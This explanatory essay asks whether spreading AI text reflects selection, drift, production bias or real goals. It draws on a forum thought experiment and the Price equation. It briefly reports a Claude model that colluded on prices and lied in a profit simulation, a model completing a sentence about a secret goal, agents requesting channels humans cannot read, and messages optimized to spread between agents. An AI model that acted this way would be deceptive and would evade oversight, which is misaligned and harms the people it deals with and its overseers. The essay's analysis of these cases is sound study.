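# When AI outputs that spread look goal-directed: population-level selection, optimization and how to tell them apart

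## How copying alone can look like purpose

People post chatbot replies on forums, other people repost them, and AI models read the results and write similar text. Over many rounds of copying, some patterns become common and others disappear. A pattern here is any phrase, style, instruction or character description that can pass from one text to another. The surviving patterns can look as if something wanted them to spread. One explanation is population-level selection, in which the mix of patterns changes because people or models copy some more than others, whether or not anyone intends the result. Optimization is a different process that scores options against an objective and changes its output to raise the score. The difference matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, because a model with its own aim is a different problem from many readers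 preferring a certain kind of post.

Suppose people post chatbot replies on a forum. On the first day it holds 10,000 replies, and 100 of them end with a line like "pass this on to someone who needs it". The chatbot produces this line only because some of the human writing it learned from ends that way. Each day, readers repost the replies they like, and the next day's forum contains only those reposts. A few readers do what the line asks, so a reply with the line gets 11 reposts for every 10 that a reply without it gets.

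After ten days, the request has gone from 1% of posts to 2.6%. It appears in slightly more than half of them after fifty days and in more than 99% after a hundred. The chatbot has not changed in that time, and still includes the request in about 1% of its new replies. But a visitor who arrives on day 100 finds a forum full of chatbot replies that include a request to pass them on, and may well conclude that the chatbot is trying to spread its words.

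Copying is rarely exact, and the changes make the illusion of purpose stronger. Someone shortens the request, someone else adds a reason ("it helped me"), and if a change brings in a few more reposts, the new version overtakes the old one. Over time, the ending could read as if a copywriter had tested dozens of drafts. Paper chain letters are the familiar human example. The individual steps are intentional, since every reader reposts for some reason. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on how machine-written text feeds back into language, cites the linguist Keller's account of language change as an invisible-hand process, in which people mean something by each thing they say but none of them intends the direction in which the language shifts.

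### Variation, inheritance and unequal copying

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. For the forum, that means variation (some replies carry the request and others don't), unequal copying (readers repost one kind more) and inheritance (a repost keeps the original's ending). Selection requires all three. If every reply ended with the request, readers would have nothing to choose between. If readers reposted both kinds equally, only luck could shift the shares. If people retyped replies from memory and made up new endings at random, any advantage an ending gained in one round would be lost in the next.

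The principles apply readily outside biology because they require very little. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and wrote that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through genes or through culture. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster.

Selection can also happen where nothing has a brain. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, in a test tube with its building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. When they added a chemical that interferes with the copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. At those rates, 41 minutes with the chemical multiplies the ordinary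 type about a thousandfold and the mutant more than a millionfold. A molecule has no goals, but the mutant's faster copying can make it look as if it had sought a way around the chemical.

A population that meets the three conditions can evolve by natural selection but will not necessarily do so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, quotes a 1985 restatement in which Lewontin called the conditions necessary and sufficient, which seems too strong. On the forum, if people posted so many fresh replies each day that reposts were a small part of the total, the request would stay rare however common it became among the reposts.

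Much of the vocabulary for applying these ideas to culture comes from Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which introduced "meme" for a unit of cultural transmission or imitation, such as a tune, a catch-phrase or a fashion in clothes. A meme is one kind of replicator, which Dawkins later defined as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Successful replicators last a long time, multiply quickly and copy accurately. Blind selection makes genes behave as if they were purposeful agents, though they are not. "Genes are trying to increase their numbers" is therefore shorthand for saying that the genes we see around us tend to be the ones whose effects increased their numbers. Likewise, "the endings are trying to spread" means that the endings a visitor finds on the forum are mostly the ones that readers reposted.

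The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that researchers have by and large abandoned the memetic approach and taken some of its insights into other theories of culture. Dawkins admitted to being on "shaky ground" about copying accuracy, since people alter ideas as they pass them on. It is also hard to say where one meme stops and the next begins, such as whether a symphony is one meme or many. The forum argument still holds, because selection does not need exact copies, only copies that resemble their source more than they resemble a randomly chosen post.

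A more serious doubt is how much selection explains in culture, even where it operates. In *Cultural Selection*, Lewens (2024) argues that selection isn't needed to explain how practices improve, and stresses human agency, meaning that people see what would work better and change their practices. On the forum, an example would be a user who notices that the request does well and starts adding it by hand.

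### What language models bring to it

AI now has a part in every stage of this process. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the generation, transmission and selection of cultural traits as things AI is changing.

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in a large collection of documents (pre-training), then adjust it so that its replies in a dialogue are closer to what the developers want (post-training). After that, the model normally stays fixed while people use it. The prompt is the text a user gives the model. The context is all the input available to the model as it writes, which can include the prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, instructions from the company and any web page it has just opened.

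A pattern can get from one AI text into another in several ways. A person can paste it. A model can encounter it in its context and repeat it within seconds, without learning anything that lasts beyond the conversation. The pattern can also end up in a later model's training data, a route that takes months, and that model may then produce it without anyone asking for it.

A whole character can spread through copying. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, explains how a model comes to voice one. Pre-training documents are full of speakers, real and invented, and a model that predicts their words well has to learn how many different people and machines talk. These characters, which the post calls personas, have their own manner and stated wishes, and often a name. Post-training refines one in particular, the helpful Assistant that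 users normally meet, though the context can still bring out others. In one of the post's examples, text inserted at the start of the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, began a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model finished it with "making paperclips", a common goal of machines in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any of Claude's post-training encouraged that goal, and think the model filled in a likely line for an AI character.

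The term "persona selection" can cause confusion because it has two nearly opposite meanings. In Anthropic's account, a single model settles on one of the many characters it can voice, and no copies compete. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay about AI characters that users passed to one another in 2025, uses the term for selection among copies as they spread. The essay treats the persona as a symptom and the underlying text pattern as the thing that replicates. If that is right, a character can express only goodwill even though the text that produces it is common only because it gets people to post it.

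### Six explanations

Suppose that some AI output is spreading and looks bent on it. At least six things could be going on.

The output may come from a model-level goal, which is an aim that the model's own processing pursues. A model with such a goal would change its behaviour if the behaviour stopped serving the aim. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a business for maximum profit, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. Humans supplied the aim, and the collusion looks like a means to it.

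A training reward, the score that developers use to make some outputs more likely, can produce a habit that serves no purpose. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the frequent goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favour answers that mentioned creatures.

The imaginary forum is an example of population-level selection, but clean real examples are harder to find. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision), opened in January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding that about a third of the forum's messages duplicated viral templates, but this does not show that the templates spread because of their wording. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) produced messages that spread by getting each agent to pass them on, but they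 did so through optimization, using a search that scored candidate messages on how well they spread.

A pattern can also be common because of production bias, the tendency of a writer or model to generate certain patterns regardless of how well they spread. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 604 of the 750 answers (80.5%) compared time to a river. None of the models was copying another's answer, but someone who saw so many river metaphors across the web could easily mistake them for a fashion. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had reported that answers from 25 models fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. The re-analysis found one dominant image and a long tail of others, with the weaver in only 13.6% of the new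 answers. Copying may still have contributed at an earlier stage, since Jiang and colleagues name shared training data and machine-written text in that data as possible causes of the similarity between models.

Drift is change that results from which copies happen to be made. If a word occurs once in a 10,000-word text, and we make a new text of the same length by drawing words at random from the old one, with replacement, there is about a 37% chance that the new text won't contain that word. Once the word is missing, later rounds can't bring it back, however useful it was. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), which trains each model on samples from the previous one, compares the loss of rare words with a simple baseline like this. Real models also introduce errors. A small character-by-character model misspelled most rare words in its first generation, so chance was not the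 only cause.

Sometimes a person wrote, prompted or promoted the text. Agents on Moltbook appeared to found a religion and declare hostility toward humanity, which made news worldwide. Li examined six of the platform's viral phenomena and traced none of them to a clearly autonomous agent. Four led back to accounts whose irregular posting times suggested human involvement, though this evidence is indirect because an agent can post irregularly for other reasons. Of the other two, one grew out of the platform's design and one showed mixed signs.

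Several of these explanations can apply to the same output. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) gives more than one reason why some Moltbook agents asked for encrypted channels that humans could not read. Models have been trained on a lot of science fiction and on many Reddit posts asking to move to private messages, so they are likely to write such requests. A researcher who looked into the most viral screenshots also linked two to humans marketing AI messaging apps and found that another showed a post that never existed. Once one bot posts on such a theme, the post enters the context of every bot that reads it and prompts more posts like it. Kahn contrasts this with a 2017 Facebook experiment that also led to headlines about bots with a secret language. In that experiment, negotiating bots drifted from English into a shorthand because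 training reinforced whatever helped them negotiate and gave them no incentive to stick to English.

One cause can also lead to another. Selection among copies could act on the request only because a production bias had already put it into 1% of the forum's replies. In the goblin case, a reward started the habit, and OpenAI then found many of the creatures in text it had used to train a later model. Reward and goal can also be hard to tell apart. Marks and colleagues imagine a model, trained to keep users engaged, that learns to switch to whichever persona holds the user's attention. None of the personas has the goal of holding attention, but the system as a whole behaves as if it does.

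Researchers can sometimes separate the causes. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of Moltbook, compared behaviour before and after the agents' instructions changed. Posting volume and spam shifted with the instructions, but the flattering tone and uniform vocabulary, which the paper attributes to the models themselves, did not. The visitor to the forum on day one hundred can't make that comparison and has only a page of replies, which would look much the same under any of the six explanations.

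## When does a system count as having a goal?

Whether a chatbot is trying to spread its words depends partly on what counts as having a goal, and people disagree about that. Some definitions are based on a process inside the system. Others are based on how the system came about, how well we can predict its behavior by assuming it has goals, or what it would do if its circumstances changed.

### Searching, steering and habit

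One strict definition depends only on a system's internal workings. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer by this definition, because it holds water in the bottle only as a result of a person's search for a design that would. Hubinger and colleagues use "purpose" for what a designer or training process optimized a system to do, and "goal" for what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. All AI systems have a purpose in this sense, but whether a given one has a goal depends on the algorithm it runs.

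The argument for looking inside a system is that some objective can be found to fit any behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, maximizes an objective that scores 1 if it does what bottle caps do and 0 otherwise, which tells us nothing about the cap. An objective that a system computes with is more informative, because it should keep shaping behaviour in situations nobody has seen yet. But the definition may include or exclude the wrong systems. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger described it as "very mechanistic" and optimization as notoriously difficult to define, and the paper acknowledges that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

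Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) replies that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only half of what people mean by optimization. In a selection process, an algorithm repeatedly builds and scores candidates, and only the final choice matters. In a control process, there is only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten paths and keep the best, so it has to correct its course as it goes. Demski orders examples from a bottle cap, which senses nothing, to thermostats, plants, guided missiles and finally chess programs. A chess program is a controller in the real game, where every move counts, but it selects each move by searching through many. Only the chess program clearly meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, yet plants achieve complicated things with no explicit target inside them. Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before the chess program.

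Demski uses "selection" to cover simple filters and natural selection as well as the central example, searching and scoring, which is a form of optimization. The imaginary forum can be a selection process in this broad sense without anyone on it optimizing, because nobody there scores endings against an objective. Control, the other half of Demski's distinction, matters for chatbots too. A model that brought every conversation back to the subject of sharing, whatever the user said, would be steering towards an outcome without ever comparing plans, so a test for internal search would miss it.

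A lot of purposeful-looking behaviour no longer serves the outcome it was selected for. Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), which draws on the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides, uses taste as an example. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them left more descendants. People still like them, even though ice cream is now cheap and the liking can harm them. Someone whose deliberate goal was to maximize copies of their own genes would eat a cookie only if they were starving. People eat cookies because they taste good, so they are executing an adaptation, a trait left by past selection, rather than maximizing fitness.

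Knowing that someone likes sugar helps predict what they will do in an ice-cream shop. It doesn't help to add that they are maximizing fitness as their ancestors' world would have rewarded it, with the taste for sugar as just the means. A theorist could still make this claim, and object that denying it confuses why an organism behaves as it does with how. But the claim is weak because it could be made whatever people did. The forum chatbot may be similar. If it learned only the habit of sometimes ending with "pass this on" from human writing, it would write the line just as often in a private notebook that nobody else could read.

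### Purpose without a mind

Selection can be about one property and carry another along with it. The philosopher Elliott Sober separated the two in the 1980s, and Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, restates the definitions. There is selection *of* a trait if individuals with it have higher fitness on average than those without it. There is selection *for* a trait only if having it causes them to survive and reproduce better. Sober's illustration is a child's toy. As *From Toys to Games* describes it, the toy contains balls of different sizes and colours, and platforms whose holes get narrower towards the bottom. Shake it and the smallest balls end up lowest. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, the shaking has selected green balls, but it has selected them for being small. (The toy leaves out copying, since shaking it makes no new balls.)

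On the forum, the request spreads because a few readers comply with it, so there is selection for the request. But suppose readers ignored the request and reposted replies for their warmth, and the chatbot's warm replies were more likely to end with the request. The request would still spread throughout the forum, but through selection for warmth. A visitor who saw the same page and assumed the request had spread because readers complied with it would be wrong.

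The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that "selection for" makes sense only if a mind chooses or if there are laws about which traits are fitter, and that evolution has neither. Sober replies that the phrase is an ordinary causal claim. Resistance to DDT caused some insects to survive spraying, and nobody had to choose them for it. Fodor had conceded that a sorting toy's mechanism determines which property it sorts for, and Sober sees no reason why mechanisms in nature can't do the same.

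Some philosophers go further and define purpose in terms of this kind of history. On the selected-effects account, developed by Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of it did that caused selection to favour it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is pumping because that is what helped our ancestors survive. The best argument for the account is that it explains how a trait can fail to perform its function. A heart that has stopped is still for pumping, which is hard to explain with a theory based only on present behaviour.

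If Millikan and Neander are right, the line on the forum really has a purpose, which is to get people to repost it, and a copy that everyone scrolls past has failed to serve that purpose. The line's purpose implies nothing about the chatbot's goals, just as a heart's function doesn't imply that the heart has intentions.

A common objection is that an exact duplicate of a person, formed by chance a moment ago, would have a heart with no function, because the duplicate would have no ancestors. Defenders generally accept this. A similar case would arise on the forum on day 100, when most of the requests on the page descend from a hundred days of reposting and a few, identically worded, come from replies the chatbot has just written. The reposted requests get their function from the forum's readers, but the others descend from the human writing the chatbot learned from. Whether the new requests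 have the same function depends on whether such lines spread in that writing for the same reason.

Daniel Dennett's account of goals requires less of a system's history and inner workings. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. We could work through its physics, study its program, or treat it as a player that wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett calls the third approach the intentional stance. For a strong program, it works, while the other two are far too slow. Dennett holds that there is no deeper fact about the computer's goals that the intentional stance leaves out.

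Dennett treats evolution the same way. Ants carry their dead out of the nest in response to a chemical cue, with no idea of death or hygiene. There is a good reason for the behaviour that no ant ever had, which Dennett calls a free-floating rationale. He is happy to say that evolution "chose" the behaviour for that reason, meaning that nobody did. *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (Dennett, 1993) argues that evolutionary and intentional explanations are of the same kind. Selection can only filter, so nothing happens if a useful variant never turns up. Some engineers are similarly limited and adopt a good design only if it happens to occur to them. No system, human or otherwise, responds perfectly to reasons, and Dennett sees only differences of degree.

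This view is somewhat plausible for the forum. A visitor who thinks "these endings are trying to spread" will correctly expect a new version of the line to do well if someone adds a persuasive reason to it. von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, replies that the intentional stance is more elaborate than selection requires, because it explains behaviour by beliefs as well as desires, and evolution's supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation. A human copywriter who is wrong about what readers like will write the wrong ending, but the mix of endings on the forum can't be wrong about readers in that way because it follows what they repost.

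*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, argues that we lose nothing by treating a hammer as a mere tool, but that treating a language model as one hardly helps us predict its output, which is in practice indistinguishable from a person's. That is a good reason to take the intentional stance toward a chatbot, treating it as a speaker, when predicting what it will write next. But in the forum example the stance fits both the chatbot and the population of reposts, so it is not much help in deciding which of them, if either, has the goal of making copies.

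### Asking what would happen if things were different

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent into something an experiment could check. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing, if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that has set the best price for its product fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, even though it stops the water perfectly, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

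In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes the way it intended 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. Cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that is after cheese will start heading left once it has had enough trials to discover the change. It should also switch if the experimenters keep the cheese on the right 90% of the time but make the ice so bad that the mouse usually slips the wrong way.

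The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. Changing the rule in a single trial shows nothing, because the mouse has no chance to adapt. So the experimenters change it for all trials and observe what the mouse does once it has finished learning.

Two more steps identify what the mouse is after. First, the experimenters cut the link between the mouse's position and whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The cheese matters to the mouse for its own sake, because the mouse adjusts to changes in the cheese even when nothing further depends on getting it. Second, the experimenters cut the link between the mouse's choice and everything that follows from it. A mouse that had been adjusting to get the cheese should then stop, since its choice makes no difference. If its behaviour still shifted with the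 cheese, something else would be causing the shift.

By this criterion, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, in the same way. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy stops adapting once training ends. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

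### One seed prompt, two systems

Chatbot users sometimes share seed prompts, short texts that tend to make a chatbot speak as a particular persona. Suppose one such persona ends its replies by asking the user to post the prompt elsewhere, and the prompt is spreading. The criterion applies both to a single conversation and to the whole population of copies, and it may count one as having a goal but not the other.

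In the conversation, the model's parameters are fixed, but researchers can still tell it about a change in plain words, so fixed parameters don't settle whether it has a goal. They tell it that the forums now delete any post containing a direct request, while stories about the persona stay up and spread. If the persona keeps asking, the request looks like a habit. If it switches to stories, the model may be adapting to what spreads or just following the forums' rules. To tell which, the researchers run the conversation again with the same news and add that nothing written there will ever leave the conversation. A model that follows the rules might still switch, but one that switched in order to spread would have no reason to. In another run, they say that copies will spread but nobody will read them. If the model then stops choosing the version that spreads, spreading was only a means of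 reaching readers.

A model could pass all these steps while voicing the persona and fail them without the seed prompt. The goal would then belong to the model and prompt together. It would still be more than a habit, because the prompted model might find ways to get past a moderator without having been shown them.

We can apply the criterion to the population by keeping the model fixed and changing what readers prefer. Suppose readers of the imaginary forum tire of the request on day 100, when almost every post carries it, so that a reply without it now gets 11 reposts for every 10 that a reply with it gets. The request drops below half of all posts after 52 days and is back to 1% after 100 days. The model and the wording of each post stay the same, but the mix of posts adapts to the change in what gets copied. If readers became indifferent to the request, its share would change only by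 drift. The population therefore meets the criterion, because it adapts when the effect of its endings on copying changes and stops adapting when they have no effect. It can adapt slowly and still qualify, since the criterion concerns behaviour after the system has settled.

It would be odd to conclude that the forum has the goal of producing copies. The formal result in Kenton and colleagues assumes that each agent always picks its best option, and a forum can't do that. The recovery starts from the 70 or so posts, out of 10,000, that still lack the request on day 100. Without them, nothing would have changed until someone wrote a different ending. A model with that goal could drop the line from its next reply or invent an ending that no reader had seen.

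A single copy of the seed prompt is a fixed string of words and, like the rock in the pipe, does not adapt. Its users can, and one who notices that moderators delete the prompt and rewrites it that afternoon has a goal in the ordinary human sense. When a population changes overnight, such users are a more likely explanation than unequal copying alone.

### Can anyone measure a goal?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no objective measurement of this kind is possible. It mainly criticises two other proposals. MacDermott and colleagues count a system as goal-directed to the extent that its behaviour is well predicted by assuming it is optimizing some outcome, and Xu and Rivera train classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. Some of the paper's objections apply more strongly than others to Kenton and colleagues'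 criterion.

One objection concerns the case where there is no cheese to find. Every route is then equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. This is a problem for a measure that only observes what the mouse does, but Kenton and colleagues can put the cheese back and see what changes. Their test still needs a situation in which the outcome is at stake. A chatbot given no indication that its words could spread will show no sign of trying to spread them, whatever it might do in other situations. A system may also fail to adapt because it lacks the skill. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Everitt and colleagues that addresses this by first measuring what a model can do and then measuring how much of that ability it uses.

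The objection about granularity is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. An experiment can separate any two candidates that someone has thought of, for example by offering the mouse other food, but there is always a finer distinction to draw. The persona might be seeking copies of its exact wording, conversations with its character in them, or attention from this one user. Kenton and colleagues similarly concede that the goal their procedure identifies depends on which variables the researchers include. If a model were really trying to please a user who enjoys seeing posts do well, and the researchers recorded how the posts did but not the user's enjoyment, the procedure would identify the posts' success as the model's goal.

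Goals are harder to identify when several agents interact. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse, so that each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and show that the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Kenton and colleagues' framework allows for several agents that respond to one another, but their procedure involves changing one thing while holding everything else fixed, which is impossible in practice with thousands of forum users. The procedure also treats two agents with the same objective as one. If a devoted user and a chatbot both worked to spread the same persona, they would show up as a single agent, and the procedure could not be used to determine whether the chatbot had any goal without the user.

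Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that examining a system's internals will help identify its goal, since different systems can pursue the same goal by completely different means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple tasks, then tried to train classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large language models because the networks were tiny, the tasks were artificial, and the paper acknowledges that the classifiers may be at fault. Their related point that a goal may lie partly in a system's surroundings is stronger. For example, a mouse looking for cheese might know only that it is looking for something yellow. Painting the cheese blue would reveal that, but it would not tell us whether to say that the mouse's goal had been cheese.

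The criterion still has some use despite these objections, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful tools in suitable settings. But the objections mean that a claim that "the persona has a goal" is defensible only if it names the system, the outcome and the change that the system would respond to.

### Training is a kind of selection too

Selection can produce systems that have goals, so selection and goals are not always rival explanations. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, though they caution that the analogy doesn't hold up under close scrutiny. Evolution roughly selects organisms for fitness. Most organisms, including plants, just carry out responses that worked for their ancestors. Humans also plan, and they plan for things other than fitness. Some decide not to have children, for example. Training likewise keeps the changes to a model that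 improve its score. The result may be a set of learned responses, or it may be a model that runs its own search, with an objective that only correlated with a high score during training.

Unlike the forum, training uses a score that somebody wrote. This difference shrinks when people's shares and clicks feed back into training. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop recommendation systems from pushing users towards extreme views by rewarding them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks. An earlier analysis had concluded that such a system was safe because it seemed to have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But if the developers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations will change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. By the causal criterion, the system may then be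 influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though nobody asked it to. A company that repeatedly retrained a chatbot on the replies that users shared most would build a similar loop. The series of models would adapt to whatever users shared, even if no single model had the goal of being shared.

You can't tell from a good training score what a model has learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to head for doors or to head for red things, and its training record would be the same either way. These two goals would lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red. Similarly, a chatbot that developers reward whenever users share its replies could learn a warm tone that people happen to share, or it could learn to seek sharing itself. Chatbots of either kind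 may write the same things until they meet users who share cold replies and ignore warm ones.

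## The mathematics of selection, biased copying and chance

A pattern can become more common because people copy texts that contain it more often than other texts, or because people tend to add it to the texts they copy. In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates these two effects. It applies to anything that is copied, including forum posts.

### The Price equation

The equation gives the change in the average of some trait from one round of copying to the next:

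Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The first term on the right is selection and the second is change during copying. The trait, z, is a number measured for each text. For the "pass this on" line, z is 1 if a text has the line and 0 if it doesn't, so the average, z̄, is the share of texts with the line, and Δz̄ is the change in that share. A text's fitness, w, is the number of copies it gives rise to, and w̄ is the average fitness. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive if texts with the line get more copies on average than texts without it, negative if they get fewer, and zero if they get the same number. In the second term, Δz is the average z of a text's copies minus the text's own z, and E is the average over texts in the earlier round. Multiplying by w gives more weight to texts with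 more copies.

Suppose 10% of texts have the line, and they get 1.2 copies for every 1.0 that other texts get. Copying is exact, so the second term is zero. Average fitness is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.02. The average of w × z is 0.12, so the covariance is 0.12 − 1.02 × 0.1 = 0.018. Dividing by 1.02 gives 0.0176, so the share rises from 10% to 11.8%. After twenty rounds, the share is about 81%.

The rise is slow at first and fastest in the middle. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) shows why by rewriting the covariance as a slope times a variance. The slope is the extra fitness associated with having the line, and it stays at 0.2. The variance measures how mixed the population is. It is 0.09 when 10% of texts have the line and peaks at 0.25 when half do, at which point the line gains about 4.5 percentage points a round. The rise slows again once nearly every text has the line,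 because there is little variation left for selection to act on.

The equation follows from the definitions alone and doesn't predict anything. We can fill in the numbers only after the copying has happened and we know which text came from which. Critics have compared it to telling a football team that it will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that, and that the equation likewise defines what selection is.

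### A rising curve without selection

The line can also spread without that advantage, when every text gets the same number of copies but the copier is biased. If the copier adds the line to 10% of the texts that lack it and drops it from 2% of the texts that have it, the line's share goes from 10% to 18.8% in one round and reaches about 78% after twenty. A language model that rewrites posts might have this bias if much of its training text ended with a line like it. The covariance is zero throughout, so the increase comes from production bias, not selection.

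Someone who saw the forum only at the start and after twenty rounds would struggle to tell 78% from 81%. Seeing the rounds in between would help in this case, because the biased copier's curve rises fastest at the start and levels off at 83%, while selection's curve starts slowly and approaches 100%. But copiers could produce exactly the same curve as selection if they never dropped the line and added it more often as they saw more of it. They would add it to about 2% of the texts that lack it when its share is 10%, and to about 14% when its share is 81%, with the right rates in between. A rising curve is therefore not enough by itself to show selection.

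Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, makes the same point with simulated singers. Each of 1,000 singers learns from five singers in the previous generation, and over 20 generations the songs become simpler and more predictable in all three versions of the simulation. In the first, singers with simple songs attract more learners. In the second, learners choose teachers at random but forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, singers with complicated songs have more prestige and attract more learners, but the learners simplify the songs enough to outweigh this. The graphs of the three versions look almost identical, although selection favours simple songs in the first, is absent from the second and favours complicated songs in the third.

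Biologists can often infer selection from a trend because the machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA encodes. When people and language models copy something, however, its content affects whether and how they copy it. Nettle concludes that researchers could identify selection in culture only by measuring fitness itself, which means finding out who copied whom. A forum's repost button may leave such a record. Counting a post's "copies" in the output of a model that learned from billions of texts is much harder, since each new text is influenced slightly by a vast number of old ones.

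### When copies lose the line

A pattern can also become less common even while readers prefer it. Suppose the advantage is again 1.2, but each copy loses the line 20% of the time and nobody adds it. A text with the line then leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 copies that still have it, compared with 1.0 copies for a text that never had it, so the line declines.

| Starting share 10% | Change from selection, first round | Change during copying, first round | Share after 1 round | Share after 20 rounds |
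|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of 1.2, exact copying | +1.8 points | 0 | 11.8% | 81% |
| No advantage; copiers add the line to 10% and drop it from 2% | 0 | +8.8 points | 18.8% | 78% |
| Advantage of 1.2; copiers drop the line from 20% | +1.8 points | −2.4 points | 9.4% | 3.5% |

With this advantage, a rare line can spread only if fewer than one copy in six loses it. Smaller losses still limit its spread. If 5% of copies lose the line, its share levels off at 70%. How a text is copied can therefore matter as much as how well readers like it. A line keeps its whole advantage when people paste it word for word, but it may die out if a chatbot summarises each post before passing it on.

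### Drift

So far the forum has been large enough for luck to average out, which doesn't happen in a small population. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) calculates how large the effect of luck is for text that models generate from earlier text. Suppose a pattern has share p and M new texts replace the old ones, each a copy of an old text picked at random. The expected share stays at p, but the actual share has variance p(1 − p)/M. This is the Wright–Fisher model, the standard description of drift in genetics.

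For a line in 10% of 100 texts, the formula gives a typical swing of 3 percentage points per round, while the advantage of 1.2 adds only 1.8 points in the first round. The line's share still falls in that round about 25% of the time with the advantage and rises about 42% of the time without it, so one round is very weak evidence of whether readers prefer the line. Among 10,000 texts, the typical swing is 0.3 points, so the same advantage is easy to see. An advantage of 1% would still be hard to see because it adds only 0.09 points in the first round, which is a thirtieth of the swing among 100 texts and less than a third of the swing among 10,000.

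Observing for longer helps us tell selection from chance, because the effect of a steady advantage adds up faster than random swings do. But in a small population, a line may die out or take over before that effect is visible. A line with no advantage that starts at 10% of the population has a 10% chance of eventually taking over, because its expected share never changes and its final share must be either zero or 100%. So if we look only at the lines that took over, some of them will have done so by chance.

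Chance also affects the covariance in the Price equation. If ten texts with a useless line happen to leave fifteen copies between them, the covariance for that round is positive. Gardner therefore defines fitness as a text's expected number of copies, averaged over everything that might have happened. Selection is then the expected covariance, and the rest is chance. But an observer sees only what did happen, and has to estimate the expectation from many texts or many rounds. Researchers also use drift as a baseline for real word counts, though aggregated data can't show what individuals are doing, according to *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026).

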